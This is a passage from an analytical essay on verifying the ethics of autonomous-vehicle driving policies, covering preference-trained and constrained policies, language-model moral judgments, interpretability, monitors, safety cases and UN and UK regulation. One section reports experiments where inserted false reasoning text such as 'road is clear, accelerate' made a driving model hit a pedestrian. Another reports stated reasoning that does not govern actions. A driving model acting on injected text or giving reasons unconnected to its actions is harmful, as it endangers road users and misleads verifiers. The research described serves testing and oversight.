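The motorcyclist may not find this persuasive. The lives saved at junctions are other people's, and saving them doesn't explain why the car is allowed to turn towards him. The consequentialist's best answer is that his own risk has fallen too, since injury crashes involving motorcyclists are 82% less frequent than with human drivers. But the German ethics commission required an equal reduction for everybody, and this figure is only an average over all riders, based on eight crashes. It doesn't show whether any of those eight riders was hit because the car was avoiding someone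 else.

The mileage comparison is also only with human drivers. Two policies could both be far safer than people and differ only in how they handle dilemmas, with one braking in lane and the other swerving towards a motorcyclist. Consequentialism requires choosing the policy with the better outcomes, but crash totals are not a practical way to identify it. If one fleet had 0.50 deaths per 100 million miles and the other 0.65, each would have to drive about 40 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A consequentialist with good reason to put the fleet on the road today would still need another way to choose between the policies.

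## Checking what a policy trained on ethical goals has learned

It is hard to tell two policies apart from crash totals if they differ only in dilemmas, but a manufacturer also knows what it trained each policy to do. However, rewarding a policy for minimising expected deaths doesn't guarantee that the trained policy minimises them. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the policy scores well on the training cases, and a policy can do that without having learned the intended rule.

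### Putting an ethical goal into training

The simplest way to train a policy on ethical goals is to add an ethical term to the reward in reinforcement learning, such as a penalty for each expected death. Engineers then have to set the size of the penalty relative to the rewards for progress and comfort.

A constraint keeps the two apart. Let $J(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ collects on an average drive, and $D(\pi)$ the ethical cost. Engineers set a limit $\eta$ on the cost, and the training algorithm solves

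$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \bigl[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on ethical cost. The algorithm raises it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it once the policy complies. The limit applies to average cost, so the constraint doesn't forbid any particular action. If a dilemma arises once in 10,000 drives and the worst choice adds 100 to the cost, the average rises by only 0.01.

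The third method uses human preferences. People compare pairs of outcomes, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each outcome a score $R$. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x) - R(y))}}$$

If $x$ scores 2 and $y$ scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ is 73%. Training then adjusts the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. When a checker finds a wrong choice, the raters may not have shared the intended standard, the reward model may have predicted their preferences wrongly, or the policy may have failed to maximise the score.

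### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network, trained on human preferences, that would take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The network can maintain course, swerve left or swerve right, but the researchers blocked braking, so it couldn't brake in lane beside the parade float. They wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction, so the network doesn't have to interpret images.

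Under the codebook's utilitarian standard, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. This meant maintaining course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied these ethical theories, separately chose the more ethical outcome from each pair they were shown. The reward model learned from their choices and had a 70% weight in the policy's reward. Fixed safety rules made up the other 30%.

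After two million training steps, the policy gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers trained the policy directly on the environment's own reward instead of human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve and can't be a score on 40 scenarios, where 36 correct answers make 90.0% and 37 make 92.5%. The policy trained on human feedback still clearly did badly. Always swerving left would be correct in half of the 200 scenarios, and a few lines of code comparing the three pedestrian counts should get nearly all of them right.

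Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the policy learned what the raters valued. They say the raters favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have reduced casualties. Psychologists have found a similar tendency, omission bias, in many other experiments, so the explanation is plausible in general, but it fits the details of this experiment poorly.

The policy swerved right in some of the 200 scenarios but never swerved left. A reluctance to act should have reduced swerves in both directions. If the test scenarios had the same mix of answers as the full set, 20 of them called for a left swerve, and the policy answered 17 of the other 20 correctly. The network seems more likely to have lost one of its three actions than to have learned a different ethic. Self-sacrifice doesn't explain the errors well either. The codebook counts only pedestrians,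 so a car that sacrificed its passenger to hit as few pedestrians as possible would have received full marks.

The reward model may also be at fault. During training, its scores levelled off while the policy's performance on the utilitarian standard kept falling. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted noise in the preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula makes overfitting likely when there are few raters. If both raters always prefer $x$ to $y$, the best fit makes the difference between the scores of $x$ and $y$ infinitely large, so a handful of comparisons can produce extreme scores.

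The researchers acknowledge that two raters are too few to distinguish a common human preference from a personal one. The study compares the policy's choices only with the codebook. A better test of the researchers' explanation would compare them with the raters' own choices in scenarios that neither the policy nor the reward model had trained on. Agreement in 90% of cases would mean the policy had learned the raters' values, whereas agreement in 45% would mean the training was at fault.

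Mbrice and colleagues also trained a "Kantian" policy, which reliably learned its standard. This result is no evidence that the policy learned ethics, because the codebook's Kantian answer was to maintain course in all 200 scenarios. A program that ignored its input and always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the result only as a check that their training software worked.

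### EthicAR

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a constraint instead. Li and Okhrin later retitled the paper *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. Their policy, EthicAR, chooses a speed and a lateral position on the road, and conventional software turns these into a smooth path.

Risk is again the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. For the probability, the software predicts where everyone will be and checks whether the car's outline would overlap with theirs. If so, it converts the distance between them into a probability that allows for the uncertainty of the prediction. Harm rises with the change in speed that a person or vehicle undergoes. For road user $A$ in a collision with $B$, this is

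$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed. When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s.

The "ethical" mode uses the same three principles as the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues but leaves out the discount for responsibility. The "selfish" mode counts only the car's own risk.

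Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the ethical cost is usually close to zero. The training algorithm learns by replaying stored experiences, and if it chose them at random, it would seldom replay a dangerous one. EthicAR instead replays an experience more often when it predicted that experience's reward or ethical cost badly, giving more weight to whichever prediction was worse.

Li and Okhrin trained the policy in a simulator on 1,300 real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. They compared it with versions that lacked one of its components. These are the average risks with the strictest cost limit:

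| Policy | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Ethical constraint, no memory of earlier moments | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Ethical constraint, no rare-event replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR, selfish mode | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical mode | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In one scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The policy with no ethical cost tried to squeeze past, as did the versions without memory or rare-event replay. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. This result and the table are good evidence that the method reduces risk in ordinary traffic, at least in a simulator that gives the policy every road user's exact position.

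The result is much weaker evidence that the policy learned to give weight to other people's risk. The selfish mode gave their risk no weight, yet it reduced that risk by three quarters compared with the policy that had no ethical cost. In most traffic, a car protects both itself and others by avoiding collisions. The gap between the two modes, 0.099 in the selfish mode against 0.071 in the other, is also smaller than the variation within either. Li and Okhrin write that tightening the cost limit reduced the risk to others in both modes, but in the selfish mode that risk rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099. Differences of this size may come partly from chance in training.

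To tell the two apart, a tester needs scenes in which protecting others increases the risk to the passenger, such as the parade float scene. With the risks assumed earlier, braking in lane and swerving towards the motorcyclist are equally good for the passenger, so they have the same selfish cost. With equal weights, the ethical cost is lowest for hitting the wall, which endangers the passenger.

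### Asking language models about driving dilemmas

A planner's language model picks up moral preferences from its training text before anyone trains it to drive. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 language model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. For each configuration, he measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people, affected its choices, and how far these nine effects were from the human averages. The distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in parameters, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large.

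Takemoto describes this closeness as alignment with human preferences, but a manufacturer shouldn't treat it as a measure of correctness, because a model that gave age no weight, as German and EU law require, would score lower for doing so.

Other researchers looked at the models' reasons. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of the eight would throw the switch in the standard trolley case and one declined to choose. Their answers to the trolley and footbridge cases also reflected whether the harm involved personal force and was intended, as people's answers do. According to *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), more capable models tend to give deontological reasons when the two groups are the same size and consequentialist ones when the sizes differ. A few cases are therefore not enough for a manufacturer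 to say that such a model follows one theory.

Whether researchers test a model on written dilemmas or on driving also affects what they can learn. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) notes that models often refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas at first because of their safety training. A car in such a dilemma can't refuse, because it will hit someone whatever it does. A model that answers a written question well may also still drive badly, because the text states who is in danger, while a driving model has to work that out from camera images.

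### Whether the stated reasons steer the car

Driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path seem to offer a more direct check. Beside the float, such a model might write that it is braking in lane because swerving would endanger the motorcyclist. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. Faithful reasoning has to match the action, but a match doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because the model could compute its path and a matching explanation separately.

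The direction a driving model states sometimes doesn't match the path it plans. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. They matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in 71 of 155 for Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, which is no better than a coin toss. Part of Alpamayo's low score may be due to the measure, which looks at the side on which the path ends. Alpamayo often describes small adjustments such as "nudge right", and a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left.

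Even when a model's stated reasoning agrees with its actions, the meaning of that reasoning may not influence them. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning of a model called ORION agreed with its speed 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the scene. They then inserted reasoning that had previously made ORION brake into a scene with an empty road, which shortened the distance it planned to cover by an average of 0.44 m. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 m, and replacing the whole text with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. The inserted text therefore affected the plan regardless of its meaning. Manalu and colleagues independently found that ORION and another model, AutoVLA, reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to reasoning with a changed meaning.

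Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, scored lower on agreement, but its reasoning did influence its driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, it travelled 20 m less in six seconds. When they inserted "road is clear, accelerate" with a pedestrian near the kerb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The simulator was unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the text than it would on real roads. Still, the result points to a trade-off. A verifier learns little about why the car acts from reading its reasoning unless that reasoning controls the car, in which case a mistake in the reasoning can kill somebody.

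Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, identified what a model may be using instead. They trained driving models with and without different kinds of information and scored the plans out of 100:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, and the car's speed, past path and route | 92.6 |
| Speed, past path and route only | 92.9 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.6 |

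The model trained without images planned as well as the one trained on all the inputs. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, another of their models reversed its planned turn in every sample they inspected, even though its reasoning still correctly supported the original direction. This is shortcut learning, and it works here because the scores cover three seconds of mostly ordinary driving. It would fail beside the float, because the car's past path contains no information about the people ahead.

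To strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasoning and its actions, some developers reward the model during training when the two match, as *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes. Foutter and colleagues also rewarded reasoning that fitted the scene and followed logically from step to step. Their planner responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to altered versions of rare scenes, while driving about as well. They accept that a model could pass all these consistency checks and still compute its action by some process other than its stated reasoning.

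Others propose monitoring the reasoning while the car drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers disturbed a model's sensor data. The model's path changed 5.3 times more when its written reasoning also changed. A change in the text may therefore be a useful warning, even if the disturbance changed the text and the path independently.

If the stated reason for braking is to spare a motorcyclist in the other lane, a verifier should remove the motorcyclist from the simulated scene and run it again. If that lane is now empty and the car has room to reach it, a policy that acted for the stated reason should swerve. If the car brakes exactly as before, the policy kept it in its lane for some other reason.

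### Many rules fit the same tests

Suppose a policy brakes in lane beside the float, and its manufacturer cites this as evidence that it has learned not to redirect danger. At least two other rules would produce the same choice:

| Rule the policy may have learned | Parade float | Other lane empty | Car empty, nobody beside the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never redirect danger onto people who are not already in it | Brake in lane | Swerve into the lane | Swerve into the wall |
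| Never leave the lane | Brake in lane | Brake in lane | Brake in lane |
| Never steer towards a vehicle or a wall | Brake in lane | Swerve into the lane | Brake in lane |

The two extra scenes separate these three rules, but other rules agree with the first one in all three columns. A real example comes from the Ethical Decision Head, whose codebook required the Kantian policy to maintain course every time, while an optional Kantian term in the reward penalised only swerves that would hit somebody. The two rules differ when a swerve would hit nobody, which the codebook forbids but the reward term does not penalise.

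Many different rules can fit the same test results. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and more testing reduces it slowly. If each scene is described by ten yes-or-no features, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible scenes. If the car has two possible actions in each scene, there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Testing 200 different scenes leaves $2^{824}$ rules that fit every result. For any untested scene, exactly half of these rules assign each action, so the tests alone provide no evidence about which action the policy would take there.

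In practice, networks tend to learn regular patterns rather than a random one of the many rules that fit the training data. Otherwise, they would never work on a new street. But the pattern easiest for a network to learn may not be the one an ethicist would find simplest. "Keep to the grey area between the white lines" is probably easier to learn from images than "do not endanger people who were safe".

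For a consequentialist, this is a problem of prediction. If the policy produced the best expected outcome in every case, it would not matter which rule it had learned. Under some deontological standards, the reason for an act also matters, so even a perfect record would not be enough. The doctrine of double effect permits a swerve that endangers the motorcyclist as a side effect, but not one that uses him to stop the car. Behavioural tests could not distinguish two policies that make the same swerve in every possible scene, even if one computes a route around the people ahead and the other computes what it could hit to slow down.

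This doesn't apply to every deontologist. Wright's duties of right concern only outward conduct, and so does the prohibition on redirecting danger in the earlier formula. Others might say that a network has no intentions and that the engineers' reasons are the relevant ones. A verifier could then examine design documents and training data, though these show what the engineers intended and not what the network learned.

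### What looking inside the network could add

Interpretability research examines a network's internal activity to try to work out what it computes. Song and colleagues measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. One of their models, while planning a path, gave 27% of its last-layer attention to the text about the car's own movement and route and less than 2% to the images. This fits the result that a model trained without images planned equally well. The attention measurements would be weaker evidence without that result, because a model can attend to something without using it.

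Work on moral choices is at an earlier stage. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) is an exploratory audit of a small language model on 54 prompts, including trolley cases. It relies on existing descriptions of what individual neurons respond to, which can suggest what the model is representing. But a researcher has to change a neuron's activity to find out whether it affects the choice.

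An experiment of this kind could, in principle, separate the three standards for the parade float. Suppose a verifier finds the place where a policy represents the motorcyclist's risk of death if the car swerves towards him. The verifier leaves the image unchanged, turns this internal value up from zero, and records when the choice changes:

| Standard | Choice at zero | Value at which it changes | New choice |
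|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Swerve towards him | 0.50 | Swerve into the wall |
| Minimise the highest individual risk | Swerve towards him | 0.25 | Swerve into the wall |
| Never redirect danger | Swerve towards him | The threshold for serious risk | Brake in lane |

A change at 0.50 would show which quantity the policy's choice depends on, so it would be much better evidence that the policy counts deaths than its choice in the original scene is. The verifier could repeat the experiment with the values for the passenger and the people on the road.

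Nobody has shown that a current driving policy contains such a value. A network may spread the information over thousands of neurons, mix it with other information, or never compute a risk. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues calculates each risk explicitly, so a verifier could already run the experiment on it. This is a reason to prefer learned policies that must output their risk estimates before choosing a path, provided the path depends on those estimates.

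Even a successful experiment would cover only the scenes the verifier tested. A value that tracks risk for people walking may stay at zero for people lying on the road. Interpretability is therefore better at exposing a wrong rule than at confirming the right one. If the value stays at zero when the verifier places figures lying in a simulated lane, the engineers know that the policy's choice beside the float won't account for the risk to those people, whichever standard they trained it on.

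## Deciding on release without a complete proof

Proofs, simulated tests, road records and inspection of the network all leave some dilemmas uncovered, and a manufacturer that waited until they covered everything would never release a car. Manufacturers can still limit the harm a wrong choice would do and set out their evidence so that others can look for gaps.

### A simpler controller that can take over

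Engineers who can't verify a complicated controller can put a simple one beside it. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for systems such as aircraft, the complicated controller normally operates the system. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state where the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. The engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller.

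Suppose the simple controller can only brake in lane. At 50 km/h the car needs 19 m to stop, but the two people beside the parade float come into view only 12 m ahead. By then the car is outside the region where a handover is safe, so the proof no longer applies.

The monitor does better if it enforces the earlier rule for blocked views and treats the hidden space behind the wreck as occupied. It would then trigger the brakes 19 m from that spot, half a second before the two people came into view, and the car would stop just short of them. Nobody would accept a car that braked this hard behind every parked lorry, so a practical monitor would make it slow down earlier and more gently. Neither version needs to recognise the float or choose between people.

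A handover in the last 12 metres achieves much less. The simple controller will brake in lane (A), whatever standard the manufacturer trained the policy to follow. It also needs input showing that somebody is in the lane. If that input comes from the same network that misclassified the two people as debris, the controller will fail together with the policy. A separate lidar check for solid objects makes a shared error less likely, but a check that can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box has to brake for both.

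### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A monitor could also hand over control whenever a scene differs too much from the training data. Recognizing such scenes is called out-of-distribution detection. The detector may use the network's confidence in its output, how far the network's internal activity is from the activity recorded in training, or how much several separately trained networks disagree.

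A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU classifiers assign almost 100% confidence to one answer when the input is far enough from the training data in nearly any direction. Camera images can't be arbitrarily far away because pixel values have a maximum, but in practice networks often give confident answers to strange images too.

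Estimating how probable an image is can also fail. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. Zhen Fang and colleagues (2022) later explained part of the difficulty by proving that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, because the training data contain only familiar inputs and the unfamiliar ones could be anything, including inputs that overlap with the familiar ones. Detection becomes learnable if we restrict what the unfamiliar inputs may look like, but for an unforeseen situation nobody knows which restriction to make.

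Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose the car averages 20 mph, meets one dilemma per 100 million miles, as assumed earlier, and judges the scene once a second. It then makes 18 billion judgements per dilemma. If one judgement in 10,000 is a false alarm, there are 1.8 million false alarms per dilemma, or about one every three hours. If each causes a sudden stop and one stop in 100,000 injures somebody, the detector causes 18 injuries for every dilemma it might catch. Engineers can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss more dilemmas.

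A detector that compares images with the training data may well also miss a dilemma made up of familiar things, such as the delivery van, pedestrians and motorcyclist that a simulated search would turn up. It could flag a scene that is unfamiliar but harmless, such as an overturned float in an empty car park.

### Stopping is also a choice

When a monitor raises an alarm, the usual response is to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineers' association whose terms most of the industry uses, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop where it is or pull over first. Stopping can move risk from one person to another, so it doesn't always minimise risk for everybody, as the name suggests.

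This happened in the Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another vehicle threw a woman into the path of the driverless car, which braked, hit her and stopped. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, travelling about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching about 7 mph (11 km/h). In its order suspending Cruise's permits, the department concluded that this manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

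Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and had lost track of the woman. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because it could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still.

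There were reasons to have the car pull over. Another driver may run into a car that has stopped in its lane, and the city's fire department had complained that driverless cars were blocking its crews. Pulling over gave the people behind the car some protection but increased the risk to anyone who might be under it, whether or not the software's designers saw this as a choice between them.

A consequentialist could calculate how likely it must be that somebody is under the car before the car should stay where it is. Suppose staying put carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a death in a second crash, and driving over a trapped person has a 50% chance of killing them. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 5,000. Hardly any engineer would estimate it to be that low after the car has hit an object it can't identify. Someone who believes the car may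 not injure a person to keep traffic moving would want it to stay put at much lower probabilities, possibly until it had ruled out that anybody was there.

International rule-makers have left much of this open. UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition". In April 2026 SAE pointed out that the draft rules required no report when a car reached such a condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occurred on the way there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The working group has since postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to later collisions. Canada has proposed requiring the car to select a condition as well as try to reach it, with stopping in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking space as examples (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such a rule would at least give an assessor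 a decision to examine.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers start with a main claim and divide it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a proof, a test or a record to support it. They also explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one, and state their assumptions. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence is accurate. For example, a car may have braked for people lying in its lane in 5,000 simulated runs, but if every simulated person wore dark clothes, it might not brake for someone in light clothes.

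Suppose a manufacturer has adopted the prohibition on redirecting danger and makes this main claim: on town streets with a 50 km/h limit, the car handles dilemmas according to that standard, without unreasonable risk. A sketch of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows enough wherever the view is blocked | A proof about the speed monitor, and recordings of cars passing parked vans | Hiding places the monitor doesn't recognise |
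| It detects everyone in danger, whatever their posture | Simulated and staged scenes with people lying, kneeling or partly covered | Postures and coverings nobody staged |
| When every path endangers somebody, it brakes in its lane | A proof about the simple controller | Scenes in which the monitor fails to hand over |
| Its choice doesn't depend on personal characteristics | Pairs of scenes in which testers swap the people | Characteristics nobody swapped |
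| It does the same in dilemmas nobody foresaw | None that is direct | Almost everything |
| The prohibition is the right standard | Published reasons, the law and public consultation, none of which is a test | Whether those who reject it are right |

A reviewer should not accept the fifth claim just because the four above it look strong. Those four concern conditions that somebody listed, and an unforeseen dilemma may break one of those conditions in a way the list did not anticipate. Evidence that the car brakes correctly beside vans, floats and fallen trees makes it more plausible that it will brake correctly beside a new kind of obstruction, but no one can quantify how much more plausible.

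The manufacturer can leave the fifth claim unproved and use crash records to make a consequentialist argument that wrong choices in dilemmas would add very few deaths. The safety case should then state that this argument concerns only total harm and doesn't answer the motorcyclist's complaint.

The manufacturer may also propose a small first release. At the assumed rate, a pilot fleet that drives 10 million miles a year has roughly a 10% chance of meeting a dilemma in a given year. Keeping the fleet small therefore protects people fairly well while engineers correct more common faults. But because the fleet probably won't meet a dilemma, a successful pilot provides almost no evidence about how the policy handles one, so it can't justify the larger release on that point.

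Safety cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the disaster, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard and was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. A car manufacturer also has an incentive to favour evidence that supports release. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned the US road safety agency that without independent assessment a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the car is safe enough.

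### What the technical standards ask for

The car beside the float may make a bad choice with every part working as its engineers intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards of this kind, which come from the limits of a design and not from a broken component. It divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

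Engineers are supposed to shrink areas 2 and 3. For a known hazardous scenario, they change the design or restrict where the car may drive, then test whether the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through random simulation and long drives on varied roads, and each one they find leaves area 3. The standard allows scenarios to remain in area 3 if the engineers can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They typically support this argument with a validation target, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

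The Cruise crash shows how little such a target may reveal. Cruise estimated in its recall that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver. Even at the highest rate in that range, a fleet had about a 60% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a collision.

The scheme also fits dilemmas poorly. Once somebody thinks of the float, it moves from area 3 to area 2. Engineers can then move it to area 1 by making the car approach at 37 km/h so that it stops in time. But if a tree falls across the lane and every possible maneuver endangers somebody, no change to the car's choice makes the scenario harmless. The scenario stays in area 2, and the criterion for the remaining risk has to come from one of the ethical theories.

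UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, sets requirements for the safety case. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the safety case must address or give a reason for leaving out. It also requires independent assessment and calls for indicators that show after release whether the argument still holds. For example, a team that claimed its cars always slow down behind obstructions could record how often they don't. The standard sets no pass mark for safety, and the ethical aspects of the product's behaviour are outside its scope. A manufacturer can therefore conform to it without telling the assessor whether its car would choose A, B or C.

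ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for the parts of a vehicle that use machine learning. Engineers have to derive safety requirements for the trained component, justify the quality and completeness of the training data, and plan how to detect and limit the component's errors in use. In the float case, they would have to state whether the data include people lying on the road and what follows if they don't. They can't use the standard to identify a missing combination of features that nobody has thought of.

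### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum in Geneva adopted one set of rules for automated driving. It held two votes because countries belong to two overlapping treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and approved the rules unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the same rules. Under the 1958 agreement the rules are UN Regulation No. 185, and a manufacturer whose car passes in one country can sell it in the others. Under the 1998 agreement they are Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which each country must write into its own law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

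Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The likely adoption date is therefore late January 2027.

According to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), the central requirement is that a system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and create no unreasonable risk. The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests for cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers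 would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than the others.

One manufacturer could compare its car with a model of an attentive driver's reaction time, while another could use crash records. Consumer Reports objects that comparison with a hypothetical driver isn't enough without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. Dilemmas make such criteria harder to set, because attentive drivers with a second to react would not all do the same thing.

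The January 2026 draft was more specific about collisions. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes provisions that the system's driving must not cause a collision and that, when one is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Supporters of all three ethical standards could claim to comply. Braking in lane reduces the collision speed from 50 to 38 km/h, and "its severity" most naturally refers to the collision already about to happen. A consequentialist can reply that swerving towards the motorcyclist (B) makes the expected outcome less severe, and a contractualist can reply that swerving into the wall (C) reduces the worst individual risk.

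The drafters also recognised that some collisions don't show a fault. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, one proposal would have removed "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the requirements, because cars can't avoid every road user who suddenly appears in front of them. That is fair when somebody enters a car's path without warning. But in the float case it could also excuse the approach speed, since two people hidden until the last 12 metres also appear suddenly. The assessor would have to ask whether a careful driver would have expected somebody there.

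Neither Sidley nor Gardner reports any provision on whom the car should protect when it must endanger somebody. The German and EU clauses go further by opposing the weighing of people by personal characteristics. GlobalAutoRegs does not list dilemmas among the topics for the next phase of the UN work, which runs until January 2029 and includes remote assistance, emergency vehicles and end-to-end networks.

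After release, manufacturers must notify authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on these and other significant events, and report periodically on broader trends. SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A fault that appears once in 100 million miles probably wouldn't count. Consequentialists would find that reasonable, but a duty not to redirect danger doesn't become weaker because it rarely applies.

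The draft guidance allowed assessors to run their own confirmatory tests as well as read reports, using simulation if necessary. These tests could be inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. An assessor who doubts the manufacturer's claim about hidden people could run a test with two people hidden behind a wreck. British officials have found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment, so approval doesn't guarantee that anyone checked every requirement.

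### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. Gardner expects the UN rules to inform technical approval and the Act to add British authorisation, licensing and supervision, though much of the secondary legislation was still to come in July 2026.

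The second aim concerns total safety, which a consequentialist would welcome. A fleet could achieve it while making motorcyclists less safe, provided enough other people gained. The first aim doesn't obviously prevent this either, if the government measures a driver's safety by the average number of injuries.

The British phrase has the advantage of a long history in the offence of careless driving, which a person commits by falling below the standard of a competent and careful driver. That standard is clear about speed. Under the Highway Code, drivers should go slowly enough to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, so a car that approached the wreck at 50 km/h would have fallen below the standard before anybody came into view.

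Courts have been lenient about the choice itself. In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), an appeal from Hong Kong decided in London, a car cut in front of a coach. The coach driver braked and swerved, skidded across the central reservation and hit an oncoming bus, killing a passenger on the bus. The judges found that he hadn't been negligent, because he had reacted reasonably to an emergency. They might well have said the same if he had stayed in his lane and hit the car.

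A standard based on what a careful driver might reasonably do therefore permits more than one action beside the float. Courts allow this because a driver in an emergency has no time to think. But a programmer decides in advance, as the German ethics commission noted, so the company's choice deserves closer scrutiny than the coach driver's.

### What a reviewer needs to know

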